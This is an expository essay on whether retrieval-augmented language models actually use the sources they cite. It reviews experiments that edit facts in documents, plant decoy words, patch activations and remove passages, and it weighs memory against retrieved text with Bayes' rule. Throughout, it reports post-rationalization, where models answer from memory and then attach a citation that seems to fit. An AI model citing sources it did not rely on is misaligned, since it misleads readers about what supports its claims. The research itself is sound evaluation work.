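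A second basis adds support for a claim only if it is independent of the first. If the model learned 1932 from the society's page during training, its memory and the page are one source. A claim based partly on memory may also stay the same after the society corrects its page.

### Sentences with more than one basis

A model can combine a fact from a retrieved page with one from its memory in the same sentence. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a sentence to the effect that a network hub repeats whatever it receives, while a switch can identify traffic and direct it. The only passage cited supports the part about hubs, but no retrieved passage supports the part about switches, so Xu and colleagues attribute that part to the model's memory.

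The citation may lead a reader to trust the whole sentence, but removing it would make the part about hubs look unsupported too. Xu and colleagues let annotators use a citation numbered 0 to mark facts that the retrieved text does not contain.

Mixed sentences are easy to undercount. Annotators in the same study sorted the statements in 1,200 answers by origin, attributing 87.0% to retrieved text, 9.3% to earlier statements in the answer and 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. But they were told to count a sentence as retrieved if the passages supported any part of it, so the 87.0% includes mixed sentences and the 3.1% understates how much came from memory.

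Annotators working this way can find which parts of a sentence have support, but not what each part is based on. The model may also have had the fact about hubs in memory. Finding the basis takes a further step, as another sentence about the bridge illustrates: "Varrow Bridge opened in 1932, two years before the ferry closed." The sentence links to the society's page, which does not mention a ferry. It contains or relies on three claims.

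- **The bridge opened in 1932.** The page states this. If someone changes the year on the page to 1930 and the model then writes 1930, the claim rests on the page.
- **The ferry closed in 1934.** The sentence does not state this outright, but the comparison needs it. If nothing else in the input mentions the ferry, the year came from memory or the model made it up.
- **The bridge opened two years before the ferry closed.** If the model worked this out, it rests on both of the other claims. With 1930 on the page, the sentence should then read "four years before". If it still reads "two years before", the model has probably repeated a remembered comparison, and this part does not depend on the page at all.

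If an answer cites a source for a bridge's opening in 1932 but also relies on an unstated, unsourced year for the ferry's closing, the reader never sees the claim with the weakest support. A better answer would put the link directly after "1932", state the ferry's closing year and note that no source supports it. Words like "because" and "despite" can also add claims that need support. "The bridge opened in 1932 because the ferry was unsafe" makes a causal claim that can be unsupported even when a page supports each half of the sentence.

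### The objection that models have no beliefs

The basing relation connects reasons to beliefs, and it is controversial whether language models have beliefs. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that the models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. If that is right, a model differs from the student who ignored the explanation, because she had a belief that could have rested on it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also denies that models have unified beliefs, but allows words like "belief" to be used for carefully specified functional roles.

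The functional reply takes up that offer. It replaces the belief with the model's output, and asks only that the output depend on the document's content in the right way. Let $A(q, D_v)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ when document $D$ gives the value $v$. The claim that the answer is $v$ is functionally based on the document if

$$A(q, D_{v'}) = v' \quad\text{and}\quad A(q, \tilde{D}_v) = v$$

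for plausible alternative values $v'$ and for reworded versions $\tilde{D}_v$ of the document that still give $v$. In other words, the answer follows what the document states and ignores how it is phrased. The alternatives have to be plausible because a sensible reader would reject a page on which the bridge opened in 2150. The page that only names the engineer fails the test, since it has no year for the answer to follow.

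These conditions are so easy to meet that a simple program that finds the year on a page and prints it would meet them. A claim can therefore be based on a document even if the system that produces it only repeats what the document says. The program would fail a stricter version that borrowed from the doxastic account and required the answer to change, or at least become more cautious, when the model has information that casts doubt on the page.

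Some evidence suggests that capable models exceed the minimum. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a model's degree of belief, as a single number, from its answers to some of the questions and used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

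On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Other views are stricter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that psychofunctionalists define belief by how human minds work, so they may not attribute beliefs to a system built so differently. We can apply the functional version of basing without settling this dispute, but doing so requires showing that the system's outputs respond properly to evidence. Being able to predict those outputs from a single number does not show this.

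*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) comes closer by measuring how much weight models give to the evidence in their input. Three models received the results of 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary. When they answered directly, they gave this evidence the weight of 16 to 107 tosses. When they reasoned first, the range narrowed to 58 to 67, close to the correct 64. Models that reason first therefore respond to the amount of evidence, at least when it can be counted.

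### Do model outputs lack proper basing?

Chacón Sartori concludes that model outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations" without relying on the no-beliefs objection. He himself uses terms like "grounded" in a functional sense. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. To know or understand something, it is not enough to have good grounds. The belief or action must come from them.
2. In one experiment, a model's actions succeeded more often than its explanations were right.
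3. In another, its explanations were right more often than its actions succeeded.
4. In both experiments, then, the actions did not come from the explanations in the required way.

The opening premise is the lesson of the student, and few epistemologists would dispute it. The trouble starts with the experiments.

In the first experiment, the model tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates them into machine code. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its stated explanation matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case it predicted a speed-up from fewer cache misses (failed attempts to find data in fast memory). The program did run slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed flat, so the model succeeded for a reason other than the one it gave, which is a kind of luck. It may still have chosen the change because it expected fewer cache misses,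 since a false reason can be a person's real reason, as Bobby's fortune cookie was.

In the other experiment, the model chose settings for training a neural network. Its explanations were right 90% of the time and its actions succeeded 60% of the time. Chacón Sartori describes a case where the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and responded by limiting the size of each update, but the error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Limiting updates is a textbook remedy for unstable training, so it looks very much as if the model based its action on the diagnosis, even though the action failed.

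The conclusion follows only if "proper basing" requires correct actions that flow from correct explanations, which is how Chacón Sartori uses the term. That definition makes success a condition of basing. In the ordinary sense, a doctor bases a treatment on a diagnosis even when the patient does not recover. The word "systematically" is also too strong for results from two tasks, and he concedes elsewhere that they establish a possibility but don't show how common it is.

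He also cites further experiments in which the model got worse with extended feedback, whereas outputs based on accumulated evidence should have improved. This bears more directly on whether the outputs are based on evidence, but a model can use evidence and still get confused when there is too much of it. The toss experiments also show that models give more weight to larger amounts of evidence, at least after a reasoning step.

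The argument does establish that a fluent, plausible explanation is poor evidence of why a model did something. That applies to citations too, since a citation is also a stated reason. Neither experiment tested whether the action came from the explanation, which would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changed with it. The equivalent test is much easier with retrieved text, because anyone who controls the model's input can edit the page.

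## Testing whether a model used the sources it cites

An answer that came from a page can look exactly like one that came from the model's memory, so it takes experiments to tell them apart. In post-rationalization, the model answers first and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation is faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. An experimenter can test for a causal effect from outside the model by editing the text it is given. Altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer, or at least change what the model relies on. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same.

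### Changing the fact in the documents

To test whether a model used its sources, Abbas and colleagues took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the text if the new answer contained the false number, and from memory if it contained the original. In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages.

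Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the text. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from these models' citations about whether a claim came from memory or from the text.

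The rates depend heavily on how much the edit changes the number. By default, Abbas and colleagues changed dates by 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. With changes of 120 years or more, both rates exceeded 16%. A model that rejects a page dating a 1970s film to the 1850s may have processed the page and rejected the date as implausible, so the small edits give the better estimate.

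In an early version of their test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage could then discuss events of 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that took 2016 from the heading would seem to have used its memory. Editing the titles as well cut the rate of apparent memory use for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the claims from memory with entailment models, which assess whether a passage implies a sentence. Four of these models did little better than guessing. The researchers argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support will pass. That is a good argument about ordinary retrieval, but it does not explain this result, because the edits had removed the remembered number from every passage. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited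 for its 35 claims from memory contained that number. A competent checker should have rejected those citations, so the experiment mostly shows that these checkers were weak.

### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text can change which document a model cites. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short statement from one of its answers, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a document that had nothing to do with the claim, and ran the question again. When they added the statement to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

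These figures have no baseline, since the model might have cited some of the altered documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B and this procedure:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
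3. The model answers again, and software checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

The control is the same run without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{control})$$

In this main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design. Without the planted words, the input is identical to the original, and the model gives the same answer again because it always chooses the most probable token. When Khan and Bhuyan swapped in a passage from a different question, they had to measure the control, and the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

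The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When any citation of the passage counted, the control rate was 100%, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the answer cited. The planted rate of 79% to 90% was therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When only citations on the matching sentence counted, the planted rate was 11% to 20% and the control rate was near zero.

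In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage about Ledger that contains this fact. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

They ran the test on the base model and three search agents, using four sets of questions. Developers had trained all three agents from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a known one. The table gives the attributable rates.

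| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four sets, though the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth. One would expect this because the reward depends on the answer and not on which passage the model cites for it.

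The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points with 80% probability. That is half the base rate of 14%, so the study could have missed a reduction of a quarter. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the agents cite pages they find themselves.

The table measures how often a citation changes when someone adds a decoy. It would be wrong to read it as showing that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia, which is how Khan and Bhuyan describe the result.

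The original citation of the passage about Ledger may have been faithful. A citation that does not change may still be post-rationalized if the cited passage shares more words with the claim.

More charitably, the model may have used the planted words. "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of a passage about the Joker, is weak evidence that Ledger plays the Joker, and the model's instructions were to answer only from the passages. In that case, the second citation could be faithful to the second run. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

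It cannot apply to every case, because the planted words do not always include the answer. From "Varrow Bridge opened in 1932", the software would pick "Varrow Bridge opened in". A model that cited the altered passage for the year could not have found the year there. Separating these cases from those where the planted words contain the answer would largely settle the question. Even when they do contain it, the original passage makes the full statement, so a model that cited by content should cite the original.

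### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that produce citations. Their method, activation patching, resembles swapping parts between a working car and a broken one to find the fault. Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way from its input to its output. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured how far the model's leaning towards a citation moved:

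$$\text{score}=\frac{G_{\text{patched}}-G_{\text{irrelevant}}}{G_{\text{relevant}}-G_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here $G$ measures that leaning as the gap between the scores for an opening bracket and a full stop. If the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises the −2 to 1 restores half of the difference.

Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies on a shortcut in which an early layer processes the name in the document, and the model then marks the same name in the question as one that the document mentions. Later layers add further checks. Disrupting a single component in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the leaning towards a citation, but restoring a single component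 typically recovered only 10% to 30%. A citation therefore seems to require several conditions at once.

If the model cited a document because it had used the document to answer, its internal representation of the answer should strongly influence the citation. van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the main influences on the citation. They suggest the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside answering.

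The evidence for a separate process is weak because the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap. Their choice of irrelevant documents also biases the comparison towards the shortcut. A sentence about another country's capital contains different names from the relevant document, so the comparison will pick out whatever responds to "Uganda", whether or not the model also reads the fact. A document about Uganda that left out its capital would be a better test.

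The researchers did show that the components they found control citation. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the components that citations depended on most removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But across the full set of questions, amplification increased citations of both relevant and irrelevant documents. It makes the model cite more without making it rely more on its sources.

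### Removing passages

Another way to measure a passage's contribution is to delete it and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use two such measures. For a statement $r$, a full set of documents $C$ and the cited sentences $E$,

$$\text{drop}=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)$$

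The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to make the statement. The hold is close to zero or positive if those sentences are enough on their own.

Suppose a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 with the history society's page and 0.05 without it. The log probability drops by log(0.9/0.05), about 2.9, so the answer depends almost entirely on the page. If the model has memorized the date, the probability without the page might be 0.8, and the drop is only about 0.1. Deleting every document tests how well the model can answer from memory, and the rise in probability when the documents are restored measures what the retrieved text adds.

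This method separates the contribution of the sources from that of the model's existing knowledge well, except when either would have been enough to produce the answer. Deletion is unreliable in the same case. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what models knew. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with three passages from that collection and three from another that the models had never seen. They scored each passage's contribution with four methods and used the scores to guess which passages the model already knew. The guesses were right about half the time, no better than chance.

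That result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the correct label for each passage records whether the model had trained on it, not whether the model used it to answer. An unseen passage that did not help with the question would also get a low score, so the guess about training would be wrong even if the scores measured use perfectly. Trinh and colleagues also found that the ranking of passages changed considerably once a model had trained on some of them. They treat this as a fault in the methods, but a passage's score should fall if the model relies on it less after training.

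Abbas and colleagues test this more directly, because their edited passages show whether each claim came from the text or the model's memory. They scored each method by how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and removing all the passages scored 0.62 to 0.75. The best method, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without the documents only at the disputed number. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens the signal because most of its words are not in dispute.

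Even this approach mainly detects whether a model could produce a claim without the documents. Among the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without them, which are the ones at risk of post-rationalization, the score fell to 0.65. If a system used the method to flag suspicious citations, fewer than half of its flags would be correct, at any setting and for any of the six models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet accurate enough to act on.

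The model's internal activity may hold information that its output probabilities lack. When Brink and colleagues paired facts that a model knew with unrelated passages, their classifier, which reads this activity, attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not simply responding to the presence of a document. It did worse when the unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words. Such passages resemble those with planted answers, and a classifier that struggles with them would be unreliable in the cases that matter most.

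### Training models to cite what they used

Chuang and colleagues turned their removal test into a training method. Adding the drop and the hold gives a reward that needs no human labels:

$$\text{reward}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

For each sentence, a model with 8 billion parameters proposed up to ten citations, and software kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model to prefer those citations. Its average citation score ($F_1$) rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model chose among several proposals.

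The reward concerns whether the model used a source, but GPT-4o scored the results by judging whether the cited text supported each sentence. The gain is therefore in citation correctness, and the score does not show whether faithfulness improved. The reward is also weakest where post-rationalization is most likely. If the model has memorized 1932, the reward for citing the society's page is about 0.1 instead of 2.9, because the statement stays probable without the page. Trinh and colleagues raise the same concern about treating such scores as direct evidence.

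Other training methods reward support alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a deep research model whose training reward gives a claim full marks if a judge model finds that the cited snippets fully support it, half marks for partial support and none otherwise. The paper calls this faithfulness, but a model that answered from memory and then found a matching snippet would also earn full marks. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model whenever its citation follows planted words. Nobody has reported trying this. If the words always went at the end of a passage, as in their experiment, a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the ends of passages.

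*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that comes closest to training for faithfulness. The researchers had models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". To find the right line, they removed a piece of information and sampled four more answers. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to and at most one of the four new answers matched. If at least three matched, they counted it as not influential. They then trained the model on its own answers with the final line corrected.

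The models' score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential information that the model credited and the share of non-influential information that it left out. A model that always credits the information, or never does, scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on suggestions from users. On passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions, which are closer to retrieved text, its score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training with the correct lines shuffled among the answers left the score at 0.50, so the gains did not come from learning the format alone.

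This method has the same weakness as the simple counterfactual account of basing. If the model would have answered 1932 anyway, the correct line is "none", even if it also read the year on the page. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say that "non-influential" means only that removing the information did not change the answer.

### What is known about frontier models

None of these experiments used a current frontier model. Apart from Command R+, the models tested by editing, planting, patching or removing documents had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had about 8 billion. The questions mostly had short factual answers, and the passages were fixed in advance. Larger models might be more prone to post-rationalization, since Abbas and colleagues reported that claims from memory rose with model size, but their evidence of a rise between 3 and 14 billion parameters is weak, and they did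 not test larger models.

The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested whether eleven frontier models credited users' suggestions that had changed their answers. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

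These results may not apply to retrieved pages, because how often a model credits a source that influenced it depends heavily on the kind of source. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential suggestions from users, but 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). A model that has to cite its sources may well credit too many instead, citing pages it did not need, as the smaller models did when they cited passages for claims they made from memory.

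Outsiders could already test whether a model used its sources by planting words or changing facts in the documents, since this requires only control over the documents. Patching requires access to the model's internals, and removal tests require token probabilities, which closed frontier models do not expose, according to Abbas and colleagues. The main difficulty with editing documents is that a capable model may notice the edit. The largest Qwen2.5 model repeated the false number but objected to it in about a quarter of all cases, once adding that the dates "seem unusually high". When the edits changed dates by only two to five years, it still objected in 8% of cases.

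## When retrieved text should overrule what the model learned in training

When a model's memory conflicts with a retrieved page, the memory may be right. If the model's memory gives 1934 for the opening of Varrow Bridge and the page gives 1932, at least one of them is wrong, and the model needs some way to choose. Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds: memory can conflict with retrieved text, retrieved texts can conflict with each other, and memory can conflict with itself, as when a model's answer changes with the wording of the question. The right choice between memory and a page depends on how reliable each one is, and in simple cases it can be calculated exactly.

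### A rule for two candidate years

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1934, and no other year is possible. The model's memory gives 1934 with confidence $p$, so before any search the probability of 1932 is $1-p$. A page that is correct with probability $r$ then gives 1932. It would do so with probability $r$ if the bridge opened in 1932, and with probability $1-r$ if the bridge opened in 1934. By the odds form of Bayes' rule,

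$$\frac{P(1932\mid\text{page})}{P(1934\mid\text{page})}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

These odds are above 1 when $r(1-p)>p(1-r)$. Expanding both sides and cancelling the $rp$ terms leaves $r>p$. So the model should adopt the page's year exactly when the page is more likely to be right than the model's memory.

With $p=0.8$ and $r=0.9$, the odds of 1932 are 0.25 × 9, or 2.25, so its probability is about 0.69. The model should switch to 1932, but with much less confidence than the page would justify if the model remembered no conflicting date. With $p=0.95$ and the same page, the odds are about 0.47 and the probability of 1932 is about 0.32. The model should now keep 1934 but hedge, because its confidence in that date falls from 0.95 to about 0.68.

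### Relaxing the assumptions

A bridge could have opened in any of several years, and a page can be wrong in several ways. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a general form of the rule that covers this. In the notation of the example, it is

$$\frac{P(1932\mid\text{page})}{P(1934\mid\text{page})}=\frac{q(1932)}{q(1934)}\times\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that memory gives to each year, and $\nu$ is the chance that a mistaken page would give 1932 in particular. Suppose there are ten possible years. Memory gives 0.8 to 1934 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining nine, and mistaken pages are spread evenly too. The two factors of nine cancel, so the odds are still 2.25 and the rule $r>p$ survives. (The probability of 1932 is slightly lower, about 0.65, because a little of it goes to the other eight years.)

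The rule fails when the errors cluster. If construction of the bridge began in 1932, careless writers might confuse the two dates, and half of all mistaken pages might give 1932. The odds on 1932 then fall to 1 to 2, and the model should keep 1934 even though such pages are right 90% of the time. The odds rise instead when the model's own uncertainty is concentrated on the page's date. If the model gave 1932 a probability of 0.15, out of the 0.2 it did not assign to 1934, and mistaken pages are spread evenly across the wrong dates, the odds on 1932 are about 15 to 1.

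Some facts also change after training. For these, $p$ must be the probability that the remembered value is still correct. Suppose a model was 95% sure of the bridge's toll when its training ended two years ago, and the toll changes in 30% of years. The chance that the toll has stayed the same is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so $p$ is now about 0.47. A current page that is right only 60% of the time should therefore overrule the remembered toll. An undated page may be older than the training data, in which case it doesn't have the advantage of being more recent.

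Models seem to have trouble with facts that change between successive versions of a document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested this and found that, without the document, the best model averaged only 35.39%, because models often recognized a document but could not tell its versions apart. When given the correct text, they could reject false premises that they otherwise accepted.

The rule also assumes that memory and the page are independent. If they agree on 1932, with $p=0.8$ and $r=0.9$, the odds are 4 × 9, or 36 to 1. But if the model learned the year from that same page, there is only one source and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. If the page conflicts with the model's memory of it, usually either somebody edited the page or the model recalled it incorrectly. In the second case, the model should use the page's year. In the first, the odds depend on how often edits correct a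 year and how often they introduce an error. Suppose that 80% of edits to a year replace a wrong one with the right one, and 5% do the reverse. The odds then favor the new year over the old one by 16 to 1, however confident the model was in the old one.

Finally, $p$ may be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a model reports 0.95 confidence but is right about such questions only 70% of the time. Using its reported confidence gives the page's year a probability of 0.32, when the correct figure is 0.79. A model that followed the rule with these confidences would keep its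 remembered answer too often on hard questions, where the page is most useful, and could accept the page's answer too easily on simple ones.

It also matters which number is used for $p$. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's token probabilities track whether an answer is right, while its stated confidence tracks how ready it is to commit to the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models stated up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

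### How models weigh a page against memory

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two of them. In a 2021 study, models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In a 2024 study, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and written to contradict them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions, each with a document that was either correct or altered by varying amounts. When memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models followed it less often when they were confident in their own answer or when the altered value was far from the truth. These are roughly the right factors to respond to, but the results don't show whether the models gave them the right weight.

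The most direct test of the rule is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), which used advice attributed to another model instead of a retrieved page. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers read its confidence from its token probabilities. They then invented an adviser model and told Gemma how accurate it was and that it had chosen the other latitude. With two options, a perfect reasoner would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence.

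Gemma switched answers far too readily. When its first answer was hidden from it and the adviser was 60% accurate, it usually switched if its confidence was below 0.92, though under the rule it should have switched only below 0.60. With a 70% accurate adviser, it usually switched below 0.96. Even when the adviser was right half the time, and so provided no information, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77. Some of this switching was not caused by the advice, because Gemma sometimes changed a hidden answer when it received none. But opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have.

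Showing Gemma its own first answer cut the rate at which it switched under opposing advice from 85% to 39%. So a search assistant that drafts an answer before it searches could rely more on what it learned in training than one that searches first, even when the retrieved page and $p$ are the same.

A model can judge a source's reliability badly, or it can have a correct estimate and fail to use it, a distinction that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes from an earlier benchmark. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested the use of an estimate by stating the accuracy outright. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, answered questions with four options after receiving a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the hint should change the log odds of the suggested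 answer by

$$\Delta=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The shift towards the hint should be zero when the predictor's stated accuracy is 25%, which is chance, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89, multiplying the odds by about 360. The shift increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, multiplying the odds by about 4.3 and 1.5. Both models moved towards the hint even when the stated accuracy was zero.

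The same thing happened when Guo and colleagues put hints attributed to a professor or a dog inside a mock retrieved passage. An explicit warning not to trust the passage weakened the effect but left it well above zero. These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier systems. But they show that labelling a page as unreliable does not guarantee that a model will discount it.

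Kawada and Kellis trace part of the problem to how models treat their own memory. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models and estimated how much of a model's initial preference between two answers survives when outside evidence arrives. A rational reasoner would keep all of it, which means a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models they measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, memory odds of 4 to 1 shrink to about 1.7 to 1. A page with $r=0.7$ would then overrule a memory with $p=0.8$, even if the model weighed the page correctly.

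They also found that a wrong answer is more persuasive when the model was already inclined towards it. Suppose a faulty calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If 137 is the mistake that a model tends to make on its own, the calculator's output will reinforce it. So if two sources are wrong equally often, the one that shares the model's mistakes can do more damage.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

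If the documents in a test are always wrong or always right, a model can score well by always ignoring them or always following them. To avoid this, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 36,266 multiple-choice questions in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*. Memory and text are both right in 10% of the questions, only memory is right in 30%, only the text is right in 30%, and neither is right in the remaining 30%, where the correct response is "I don't know". They also supplied the "memory" as a written passage, to treat all models alike.

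With ordinary retrieval, GPT-3.5-turbo got 54% of the questions right and Qwen 72B got 63%. Both rarely declined to answer. Dai and colleagues' system, BRIDGE, estimates how much to rely on the model's memory or on the retrieved text, then compares the two and can decline to answer. It raised the scores to 78% and 85%.

They also compared methods on two outside question sets. One pairs recent news questions with correct documents, and the other pairs questions with deliberately corrupted documents and a correct passage that stands in for the model's memory. The table gives the share of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

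| Method | News, correct documents | Corrupted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.5% | 44.4% |
| Favour the document (OPIN) | 76.3% | 23.5% |
| Favour memory (USC) | 26.3% | 70.7% |
| Weigh both or refuse (BRIDGE) | 78.5% | 72.2% |

The two one-sided methods each do well on one set and badly on the other. BRIDGE does well on both, but this result is less informative than it looks because of the dataset that trained it. In that dataset, the models' memory is wrong only about things that happened or changed after their training ended, and the cases where only the retrieved text is wrong all involve older facts. A system can therefore do well by checking whether a question is about something recent, without judging how reliable either source is. The dataset has no older facts that the models misremember, which are the hard cases for the rule.

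The questions labelled "I don't know" have a different problem. In one example, the text gives the iPhone 16 an A17 chip instead of the A18, and the memory passage is empty. Someone who knew nothing about the phone would have no reason to doubt the text and should accept it under the rule. The systems could also search Wikipedia, but a search that revealed the error would often have found the right answer too.

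These tests used old models and gave them passages labelled as memory instead of testing what they remembered. The results are therefore better evidence about the four situations than about how current models handle them.

### What a model believes and how much evidence stands behind it

The rule reduces memory to a single number, and *Same Answer, Different Future*, the November 2026 study of coin tosses, shows that this can leave out information. The study separates a belief's content (what the model predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction is worth).

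Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses and another has seen twenty in forty. If neither started with a view about the coin, both now predict heads with probability 0.5. After sixteen more tosses with twelve heads, the observer with the short record moves to 0.70, while the observer with the long record moves only to 0.57. Their beliefs had the same content but different weights. To measure weight in a model, the researchers add $m$ new tosses and estimate how strongly the final answer depends on the old proportion of heads (a slope $a$) and on the new one (a slope $S$):

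$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

If the old evidence has four times the influence of sixteen new tosses, it is worth 64 tosses.

Open models that answered without reasoning often gave 64 tosses a weight far from 64. The proprietary models came much closer. GPT-6 Sol gave a full record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but gave a summary of the same tosses only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, probably helped by its reasoning, which can't be switched off.

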